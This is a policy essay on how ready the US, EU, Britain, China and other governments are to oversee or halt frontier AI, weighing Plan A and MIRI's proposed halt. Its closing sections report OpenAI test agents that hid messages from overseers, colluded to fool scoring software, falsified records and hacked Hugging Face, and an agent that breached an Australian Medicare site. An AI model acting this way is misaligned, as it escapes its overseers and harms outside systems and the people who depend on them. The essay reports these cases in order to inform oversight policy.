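Three months later the administration tried a gentler approach. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino describes a two-page document with four layers of control (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

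The accord contained no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

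The auditors are a real addition to the companies' earlier promises. But each company hires its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the system that let most violators pass. The accord also has no trigger that would require a company to stop training a model. If an auditor found that a model was too dangerous to keep training, the board committee would only have to make sure that somebody fixed the problem. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

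A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is supposed to work out what the government itself should do. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as another of its heads. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 15 October it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of AI models.

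The most useful part of the task force's work may be a reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a channel for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. Companies have a reason to stay on good terms with officials who can impose export controls, but relying on this gives officials a good deal of discretion over which companies to forgive.

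The federal government has people who can test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, examines them by agreement with the developers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates the center helped produce, which put the best Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones in mid-2026. But the center can't make a company hand over a model, and it can't stop a model that fails its tests.

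### The case for light rules

The administration's case for leaving most of this to companies rests on competition and cost. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes steps to remove "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership, and a December 2025 order to protect companies from differing state laws. A developer with customers in fifty states could in principle face fifty sets of tests, which the smallest developers would be least able to afford. The voluntary approach has also had some results. OpenAI told the White House about Astra without any law requiring it, and six competitors have now agreed to the same set of audits.

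As a rough estimate, if Chinese developers carried on at full speed while the leading American developer stopped completely, an 18-day halt would use up about 7% to 20% of a lead of three to eight months, and a one-year halt would use up all of it. This is a good argument against long halts by one country and for an agreement with China, but a much weaker argument against a legal power to order short halts.

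Critics object mainly to who sets the standards. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, expects the task force to let the six companies create an industry body that regulates its own members. In his Council on Foreign Relations essay, *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he is broadly sympathetic to this idea but warns that nobody will trust the companies if they define safety, choose what to measure and judge their own results. He recommends that a national laboratory represent the security agencies, and that public-interest groups join the body and be allowed to complain publicly or to a government overseer if the companies ignore them.

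Nguyen's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. He attributes its legitimacy to its thousands of members and its independent board. It also has two advantages an AI body would lack. Nearly all brokers who deal with the public have to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency with its own powers, approves its rules. An AI body with six members, no legal duty to join and no regulator above it would be closer to a trade association.

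Anthropic objected to the June order for a different reason. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The order is also a problem for the argument that light rules restrain the state, because the government needed no AI statute to issue it.

### State laws and campaign money

The binding American rules come from the states. California's disclosure law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will go further with yearly independent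 audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws should improve the evidence that officials have, and the 72-hour limit is short enough to matter in a case like Astra. But none of the three creates a state body to examine a model and decide whether its training may continue. The fines are also small. If a day's delay costs a developer $50 million, as in the earlier example, a $1 million fine equals the cost of about 29 minutes of delay.

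The future of state AI laws depends partly on the federal government. Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Federal rules have been unstable too. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Policy can also change quickly within one administration. In September 2026 Trump spoke of using the Justice Department to watch the industry closely, but by the end of the month he was telling companies to police themselves.

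AI companies and their investors are also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who later signed the White House Accord for his company. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main fund supporting Trump. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safety rules.

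All of this is legal, and donors may sincerely believe that the policies they pay for are good for the country. It also doesn't show why the government treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently in June. But $100 million is the cost of only two days' delay at the rate in the example, so a developer facing a long halt could easily justify spending much more. A president who ordered that halt might be stopping a major donor's work, and a test of equal treatment should check for that situation.

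### Europe's law and Britain's examiners

Of existing laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to a conditional regime. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risk, test the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself and require safety measures. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. That equals the cost of a 30-day halt in the earlier example.

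However, the compute figure only brings a developer under supervision. The Act has no list of abilities that would require a halt. Most large developers have signed a code of practice that lets them define their own levels of acceptable risk, though they promise not to go ahead when a model exceeds them. The Commission could keep a model out of Europe, but it has no authority over a training run in California. The Act also exempts military systems.

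Opinions differ on how much influence the European market gives the Commission outside Europe. Some think developers can sell the same model everywhere and write more paperwork for European customers. Others think the European standard would spread, because the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate European version would cost too much. Anthropic's response in June is weak evidence for the second view, since it found it easier to switch off a model for everyone than to separate its users by nationality. But a developer can block a whole region much more easily than it can verify each user's nationality.

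Europe has also shown how rules can weaken after they pass. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and the rest by a year, to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay mainly affects uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the duties for the most powerful models stayed in place. The EU had a respectable reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. But an AI regulator that isn't ready would have the same reason to postpone a halt. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the whole system depends on finishing those standards and on cooperation between the AI Office, the Commission and national authorities.

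Britain has nearly the opposite problem. Its AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and has studied more than 30 advanced systems. Developers regularly let it test models before release, but it can't do so without their consent. If it found a model that could help an amateur build a weapon, it could tell the developer and British ministers, but it could not delay the release. In its favour, the institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024. Labour's manifesto that year promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but more than two years later there was still no law.

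Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI in a speech on 30 November 2026, published by the Prime Minister's Office. Britain would pursue the compact as president of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. This order makes some sense, because no leading developer has its main base in Britain. But the G20 is an unpromising place to start, because all its members, including Britain and China, have recently endorsed a non-binding American text that encourages governments to avoid creating new AI regulators.

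### What Chinese regulators can compel

Chinese regulators already have several powers that American and British officials lack. Under rules in force since 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it offers the public an AI service that could influence opinion. Officials can order a company to correct or suspend a service. The government has since added rules on labelling AI-made content, on chatbots that imitate people and on AI agents.

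Chinese regulators are also willing to act against large companies. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered app stores in the country to remove its app. A year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and the app did not return until January 2023. Few Western regulators could have kept a company of that size from signing up customers for a year and a half. But Didi had no published list of conditions to meet, which is the usual weakness.

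For a conditional regime, the assessments mostly test for the wrong dangers. They grew out of censorship, and much of what they check is whether a model produces politically forbidden content. The 2023 rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so a company could keep a dangerous model inside its laboratory without having it assessed. Chinese officials could probably still stop such a project if the leadership told them to, but it is less certain that anyone would be looking for it.

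The independence of the Cyberspace Administration's staff is doubtful because the agency is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. This probably protects them from companies better than American law protects American officials, as the agency's action against Didi suggests, but it gives them no protection from the Party's leaders. An examiner who reported a danger in a project those leaders considered vital could not turn to a court or newspaper, and the leaders who ordered the project would decide whether the report was right.

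### Two surveys of many governments

Two comparative studies published in 2026 show that the gaps are not peculiar to the largest powers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI. Its writers, mainly from two Beijing institutions, used public information up to 31 August 2026 and 22 indicators in six groups:

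- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and testing
- verification and compliance
- monitoring, early warning and response
- accountability
- cooperation and capacity building

Most countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, or for limiting what an AI system may do once it is in use. Richer countries were better prepared overall.

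The study measures what governments have announced more than what they can do, since a ministry can announce a testing body long before hiring staff for it. It leaves out military AI. One of its three leaders was a Cambridge researcher, and its contributors included staff from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, companies that the governments are supposed to oversee. This would be more worrying if the study had found that oversight was working well. It also makes fairly strict recommendations, including capability thresholds set in advance for the gravest risks, with the option of shutting a system down.

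*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines individual legal provisions in the EU and 19 countries and territories, including Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. None has a frontier AI developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official sources in each place for rules on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. They read the original texts and used AI models to help extract the provisions. They recorded a gap as a finding only after finishing the search for that place, and they asked outside experts to check for missing documents.

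Sixteen of the 20 had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none required developers to have their models tested. Of the 144 public bodies the researchers identified, nine were dedicated AI regulators, and about four fifths had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on their findings, and no evaluation institute was responsible for monitoring compliance with prohibitions.

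The prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to forbid something a person does with an AI system as to forbid an ability of the system, and this finding bears most directly on triggers. A law against using AI to make a weapon applies when somebody tries to make one, but a conditional regime needs officials to act when tests show that a model could help. Hardly any of these governments had written such a rule. Schwab and colleagues also cite a comparison that found a related gap in California's SB 53, which does not require companies to report near misses.

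A detailed guidance document can contain dozens of provisions and a short statute only a few, so 22% does not mean that governments leave 78% of the subject unregulated. The study excluded defence, court decisions and companies' own promises, and it did not examine whether anyone enforces the rules. The middle powers could not halt a frontier project by themselves, but a treaty would need some of them, for example to supply inspectors whom both the United States and China could accept, or to control the supply of chips, most of which come from Taiwan.

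### Readings for late 2026

The directions in the last column compare late 2026 with early 2025. "By consent" means that developers can refuse.

| Indicator | United States | EU | Britain | China | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent triggers | None | Compute threshold for supervision, none for a halt | None | Mainly for forbidden content | Little change |
| Staff and access | Skilled, by consent | Legal right to examine, little practice | Highly skilled, by consent | Can compel tests of public services | Improving |
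| Power to halt | Improvised from export controls | European market only | None | Strong for public services | Improving |
| Equal treatment | Doubtful since June | Untested | Untested | Doubtful near the top leadership | Worse in the US, unclear elsewhere |
| Survival | Poor federally, state laws under challenge | Law stands, parts delayed | Institute survived, no law to test | Depends on Party leaders | Mixed |
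| Conditions for lifting | None published | None published | No halt power | None published | No change |

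## How much better would governments have to be?

How far governments fall short depends on which regime they want to run. A government that nobody would trust to halt an AI model built by its friends may still be able to collect incident reports. The five regimes below are in order of difficulty.

| Regime | Tasks | Who must succeed | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Three: define what companies must report, enforce it, keep the law in force | One government | Penalties large enough to matter |
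| Independent audit | Those three, plus measuring | One government | Keeping auditors independent of the companies |
| Domestic power to halt | All six | One government | Acting against a favoured company |
| Verified US–China deal | All six | At least two governments, for about a decade | Surviving changes of leader |
| Long global halt | All six, with fewer judgements about particular models | Nearly every country that could host a project, perhaps for decades | Lasting long enough |

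Disclosure is the easiest regime, largely because it doesn't stop companies from doing anything, but that also means it isn't the most useful. In the Plan A scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the act matters but leaves the companies racing as before.

A domestic power to halt can be fairly easy or very hard to use, depending on the rule that goes with it. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, lists four tentative ideas for American law that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026:

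- Pause improvements to the most advanced models for a while, including models that companies use only internally.
- Make companies spend a minimum share of their compute on serving outside customers (say 70%) and on safety research that others can see (say 25%).
- Let companies automate AI research only with older models, such as ones that finished training at least nine months ago.
- Set a maximum level of risk and have outside assessors enforce it.

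An official could enforce the nine-month rule with little more than a calendar and records of which models a company's researchers were using, whereas enforcing the risk limit requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is. Congress could therefore make a domestic regime much less demanding by choosing rules like the nine-month rule, even if officials became no more honest.

Even a very good government can sustain a halt on its own only for as long as its country keeps its lead. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that American rules would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American work. He still wants China to adopt similar rules soon afterwards.

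### MIRI's proposal for a long halt

A detailed design for the most demanding regime comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think AI developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until it can advance safely, which might take decades. The main rules are:

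- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Research that brings superintelligence closer, or makes the agreement harder to verify, is illegal.

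The training limit is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as much.

This is a ban rather than a conditional regime, but a conditional regime could become something similar. If the trigger is met and nobody learns how to make the next model safe, governments have to maintain the halt for just as long.

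A long halt requires less judgement from officials. An inspector who finds 50 unregistered chips in a warehouse doesn't need to know what anyone could do with them. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project thinks well-meaning regulators without much expertise would find Plan S, the project's sketch of an indefinite shutdown, harder to botch than Plan A.

Enforcement would have to reach much further, though. A small company or a university department could afford half a million dollars' worth of chips, so police in every member country would have to look for sites far smaller than a data centre. Officials would also have to decide which research is illegal. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, electricity monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They expect that a deal binding only the United States and China would fail within a couple of years, when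 the next country caught up.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go further by restricting advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance and permanently placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader replied that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough that made superintelligence cheap, and each could use it in secret. Inspections would not help, so the agreement would survive only if both governments, knowing the other could cheat unseen, were honest or at least frightened enough of the technology to leave it alone.

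Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also accept that the agreement would give up America's lead and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. They include a version that starts from current conditions and builds up to the full agreement in stages. Agencies could use the early stages to learn how to find chips and inspect sites. Staging does less to make the agreement last, because a new leader can abandon the process at any stage.

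### Multiplying the six tasks

Suppose a regime works only if a government succeeds at all six tasks, and that success at one has no effect on the others. The chance that the regime works is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

All the probabilities that follow are illustrative. If a government has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the six tasks, its regime works only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). At 95% for each task, the figure is about 74%.

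A regime may be worth having even if it will probably fail. In the starting example of the break-even condition, the regime needed a 20% chance of success, which requires governments to have about a 76% chance of succeeding at each task. Someone who fears that failure often brings tyranny, and so needs a 50% chance of overall success, should require an 89% chance at each task. Large disagreements about how much harm a failed regime would do therefore lead to fairly small disagreements about how reliable governments must be at each task.

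Real governments are better at some tasks than others, which changes what they should improve first. For example, a government might have a 90% chance of succeeding at each of five tasks but only a 30% chance at the sixth.

| Change | Five stronger tasks | Weak task | Chance that the regime works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 18% |
| Perfect the five stronger tasks | 100% | 30% | 30% |
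| Double the weak one | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| Bring the weak one level | 90% | 90% | 53% |

Making success certain at five other tasks would raise the overall chance of success less than doubling the chance of success at the weakest task would. This is another reason to doubt that falling corruption is the best sign to watch, since less corruption might improve how governments do at several tasks but not at the weakest one.

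By the same rough arithmetic, a government with a 90% chance of succeeding at each task would manage disclosure 73% of the time, independent audit 66% and a domestic halt 53%. A deal that needs both the United States and China to succeed at all six tasks would work 28% of the time. To raise that to about 54%, close to the figure for a domestic halt, each government would need a 95% chance at each task, halving its failure rate on each.

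The tasks are not really independent, and assuming they are can cause a large error. Suppose that half the time leaders are good and have a 95% chance of succeeding at each task, and half the time they are poor and have a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but the regime works about 41% of the time instead of 26%, because the failures are concentrated under the poor leaders. If governments are like this, the regime's chance of working depends heavily on who is in office when it is triggered.

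Governments can repair some failures too. If they notice and correct half of them in time, an 80% chance at each task becomes 90%, and the chance of succeeding at all of them rises from 26% to 53%. A legislature can raise a fine that is too small, and officials can rewrite a trigger that a company has evaded, but neither can undo the publication of a model.

### What Plan A takes for granted

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic because the American government in it does what his team recommends. According to *Introducing Plan A*, America "makes only good choices", while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have reason to.

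In the scenario, AI becomes the biggest issue of the 2028 election. The next president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. By the end of that year, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI compute, and most of the world has joined. The deal must then survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036. So the plan needs one president who will impose huge costs on the country's most valuable companies, a Congress and courts that allow it, and successors who maintain a costly policy they did not choose.

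The writers had a stricter rule for China, whose behaviour had to be believable. They think Beijing would agree because it shares many of the same fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Friedman doubts this because he thinks Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to better AI under foreign inspection.

A reader of *AI 2040* pointed to political assumptions that the paper leaves unstated. One is that by 2028 American politicians will see AI and China as a single problem, although most now treat them separately. Another is that AI companies will stay in private hands. The reader argued that candidates compete to offer the simplest solution, and that if voters were alarmed enough to demand drastic action, a president could take the companies over. American regulators would then be judging their own government's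 project, which would make it much harder for them to order a halt.

*Introducing Plan A* also expects AI to provide some of the needed improvement in government. It describes trustworthy AI forecasters helping voters and politicians see which policies would work, which revives a political system it calls "usually sclerotic". That might help in the 2030s, but the president has to make the riskiest decision in 2029, when the forecasters would be less capable and politicians would have had little time to learn whether to trust them.

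The AI Futures Project has tested its ideas in about 100 role-playing exercises. Around ten began with the United States and China already informally agreed on something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these went much better on average. Some still failed. In roughly two, governments limited compute but could not see what companies did with it, safety research made little progress, and a new administration let the companies race again until AI took over. In another, the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. About ten games among people interested in AI risk cannot show how often real governments would fail, but leadership caused trouble even though the players started with the agreement.

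### The odds its authors give

The people who wrote Plan A do not expect governments to adopt it.

| Question | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Will governments adopt Plan A? | 3–15% | Five of its authors, according to Hamamoto |
| Will they adopt Plan A or something like it? | 5–20% | The authors, according to 80,000 Hours |
| Would the agreement collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years? | About 48% | The project's analysis, according to Friedman |
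| Would there be a total catastrophe even under the plan? | About 15% | Kokotajlo, according to 80,000 Hours |

Hamamoto traces the 3–15% range to a supplement by Eli Lifland, one of the plan's six authors, which collects estimates from five of them. The range from 80,000 Hours is higher probably in part because it covers anything similar to the plan. Kokotajlo had also raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to the host of the August Lawfare interview. That would bring the top of the lower range close to 20%, but it does not explain why the bottom differs.

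The 15% chance of catastrophe is lower than some of the project's other figures. According to Hamamoto, individual authors put the chance of AI taking over under Plan A at 19 to 30%. They may be answering a slightly different question, since Lifland's comparison covers both good and bad attempts to carry out the plan. By any of these estimates, adopting the plan would leave a risk that people would not tolerate from any other technology. Kokotajlo defends it by arguing that every alternative he knows of is worse.

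Friedman cites a 48% chance of failure within ten years, which is about 6.3% a year if the risk is constant. At that rate, an agreement would have only a 14% chance of lasting 30 years. To give a 30-year halt an even chance, governments would have to cut the yearly risk to about 2.3%, little more than a third of the 6.3% estimate. The true risk would vary, since it could fall as the agreement becomes a habit or rise as AI grows more valuable and the agreement becomes more tempting to break.

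This is also the main reason the AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to Plan S. Hamamoto quotes its view that even a good shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". Safety researchers would have had weaker models to study in the meantime, so the race would restart with less progress on safety. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that evidence deals could stay stable for decades would be a strong argument for something closer to Plan S. The choice therefore depends partly on whether the worse weakness in government seems to be regulators misjudging dangerous models, which favours a shutdown, or leaders abandoning agreements, which favours Plan A.

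Lifland's comparison includes a less ambitious option, in which the United States uses domestic regulation to slow its companies by at least two months, without a deal with China. The five authors give this an 8–25% chance. Lifland thinks it would give the world a 45% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, compared with 25% in a race at nearly full speed and 72% under Plan A. By those figures, domestic regulation would add 20 of the 47 percentage points that Plan A adds, and would require action from one government instead of two. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, and his colleagues disagree widely. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt, another author).

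### Each country's missing strengths

Friedman complains that Plan A assumes each country has the other's strengths. This complaint rests on the view that a government's capacity varies by task, and that being frightened enough does not give it abilities it lacks. China is good at financing data centres and allocating land and power, but bad at openness and at credibly limiting the Communist Party. The United States has stronger courts, more private expertise and more allies, but is slow to direct companies.

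Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of honest measurement and a 50% chance of effective enforcement, and China has the reverse. The chance that both countries succeed at both tasks is about 20%. A planner who used the higher figure for each task in both countries would overestimate this chance at 66%.

Verification could narrow the gap on China's side, but only Congress could narrow it on America's.

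Friedman raises another objection, which better governments would not resolve. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which makes the deal attractive in Beijing and hard to accept in Washington. A deal that preserved a large American lead would have the opposite problem. If there is no division of the benefits that both countries prefer to racing, even perfectly honest and competent governments would fail to agree. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which all matter to the chip supply, would want something too.

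Kokotajlo thinks the concession to China is smaller than it looks. He told 80,000 Hours that China is probably getting the algorithms already, because security at American companies is poor, and that the United States keeps its lead in compute throughout the scenario. He may be right, but a president would have to defend publishing the country's most valuable research to voters who had just heard that China was stealing it.

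The project's general defence is that Plan A is a recommendation. Its announcement calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for", and *Introducing Plan A* presents it as a minimum standard, saying that when a politician proposes a ban on data centres or weaker safety rules, people should ask whether the proposal would lead to an outcome as good. Kokotajlo adds that nobody knows what will be politically possible after a few more years of AI progress, and that experts in Washington are much better at judging what is possible now.

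That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the scenario as a forecast, but a weaker one to Friedman, who objects that a plan cannot be stress-tested if it assumes the political change it depends on. The comparison with other proposals is also fair only if every proposal is assumed to have the same government. A ban on data centres would look much better too if America made only good choices. Lifland's estimates partly avoid this problem by allowing for bad attempts at each plan, and Plan A still comes out ahead.

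Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, crisis hotlines and concessions that each side could reverse, backed by domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. Plan A would be a distant goal. Since July, Kokotajlo has come to favour starting with domestic regulation, so the two now disagree mainly about how quickly the later steps must follow. Friedman's gradual approach makes more sense if dangerous AI is decades away, but Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated by about the end of 2028.

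### Modest repairs and exceptional leaders

Ordinary governments can run a disclosure regime, and some already do. They mostly need larger penalties. Independent audits require one good agency and a change in who chooses and pays the auditors. The companies would resist that change, but it does not require the rest of the government to be unusually honest.

A government that is good at a few specific things could establish a domestic power to halt AI models. In the United States, the largest gaps are in the law, which lacks a published trigger, a power that covers training as well as release, and stated conditions for lifting a halt. The order against Anthropic in June showed that officials could act within hours. A statute could fill those gaps without any improvement in the country's corruption score. It could not guarantee that a president would halt a donor's model, but if the halt began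 by default, the president would have to cancel it publicly. The institutional changes needed are modest, but a leader would also have to make a decision that few would welcome, though some might make it.

A verified US–China deal needs leadership well above the present range, in both countries at once and for about a decade. The best evidence for this is that the people who wrote the plan want it to happen, yet mostly put the chance at 15% or less.

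A long global halt requires less technical skill from governments than Plan A, but more persistence than they have usually shown. An arms agreement has lasted that long before. The INF Treaty survived for about three decades, but the missiles it banned were not becoming more valuable every year, as AI would be.

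## Could governments improve in time?

Governments could probably set up simple domestic rules, and a small agency to enforce them, within two or three years. They are unlikely to become much more honest or competent in general that quickly, and according to some forecasts they have little more time than that. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing group Apollo Research, told senators on 30 September that leading developers could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028.

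Richard Ngo expects slower change. The AI Futures Project paid him to criticise drafts of Plan A, then asked him to publish his remaining objections. He thinks that in 10 to 20 years, control over AI will matter about as much as control over the American or Chinese armed forces does today. He argues that if people ten or twenty years ago had seen today's AI test scores, they would have expected AI to have transformed the world by now, and it hasn't. Kokotajlo replied that companies already use AI to speed up their own research, which he thinks is probably AI's most important effect. Ngo's schedule leaves time for most kinds of reform, but on Kokotajlo's a reform has to be working by about the end of 2028.

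### What the OpenAI break-ins changed

A frightening incident can make governments act quickly, and at least two happened in the summer of 2026. On 8 July OpenAI began testing thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to leave each other messages. Many had tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, so they worked together to fool the scoring software. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

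The other incident, in Australia, took much longer to come out. As Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a government website for Medicare statistics on 19 June and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the break-in by 12 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody dealt with the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

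OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the break-in and at least 29 more to report it, and Australian officials then took nine to tell their own leaders, for a total of 92 days. A 72-hour reporting rule like New York's would have saved about 26 days. It would not have shortened the first 54, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the break-in.

Officials in Washington responded mostly with requests. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* on 23 July that the White House was monitoring the incident. On 3 August, a House committee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley's investigation followed in September, according to Solender and Curi's *Scoop* (2026). Hawley said that Altman had declined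 an invitation to the hearing on 30 September. The White House Accord of 29 September left the companies' promises voluntary.

The most detailed public account of the Hugging Face attack came from outside government. Wijk and colleagues, who work for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, which chose to let them in. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. A government with its own inspectors and a right of entry would not have needed the company's permission.

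Australia has gone further than the United States, but so far it has mostly planned new capacity rather than built it. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, found that the government's procedures, designed for malicious hackers, did not suit a novel incident like this one. On 10 November the government promised an AI safety regulator, which ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes as a response to the break-in. The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents rapidly. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

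Scandals have led governments to create working inspectors before. The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts, and the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to accounting fraud the following June. In July 2002 the United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created an independent board to inspect companies' auditors. The board began inspecting the four largest audit firms in 2003, less than two years after the first scandal. But investors had lost billions, whereas Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the Medicare break-in minor. Congress also already had bills to work with when the second scandal broke.

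The writer Peter McCluskey thinks that warnings about AI are roughly on track to scare governments into something like Plan A, though he has little confidence in this. He argues that opinions are changing so fast that politicians' current views are a poor guide to what they will think next year. He compares the obstacles with those facing a nuclear deal in the late 1940s, and worries about how long the real nuclear deals took. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the superpowers did not sign their first major treaty, a partial ban on nuclear tests, until 1963, after years of talks and ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. This suggests that a crisis helps most when someone has already worked out what to do.

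Relying on warnings is dangerous because the first one to frighten governments enough might also be a catastrophe. Warnings could also become harder to see. The ExploitGym agents looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scoring software, not people. More capable agents that tried to deceive people might leave governments with less evidence to alarm them.

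### One strong agency

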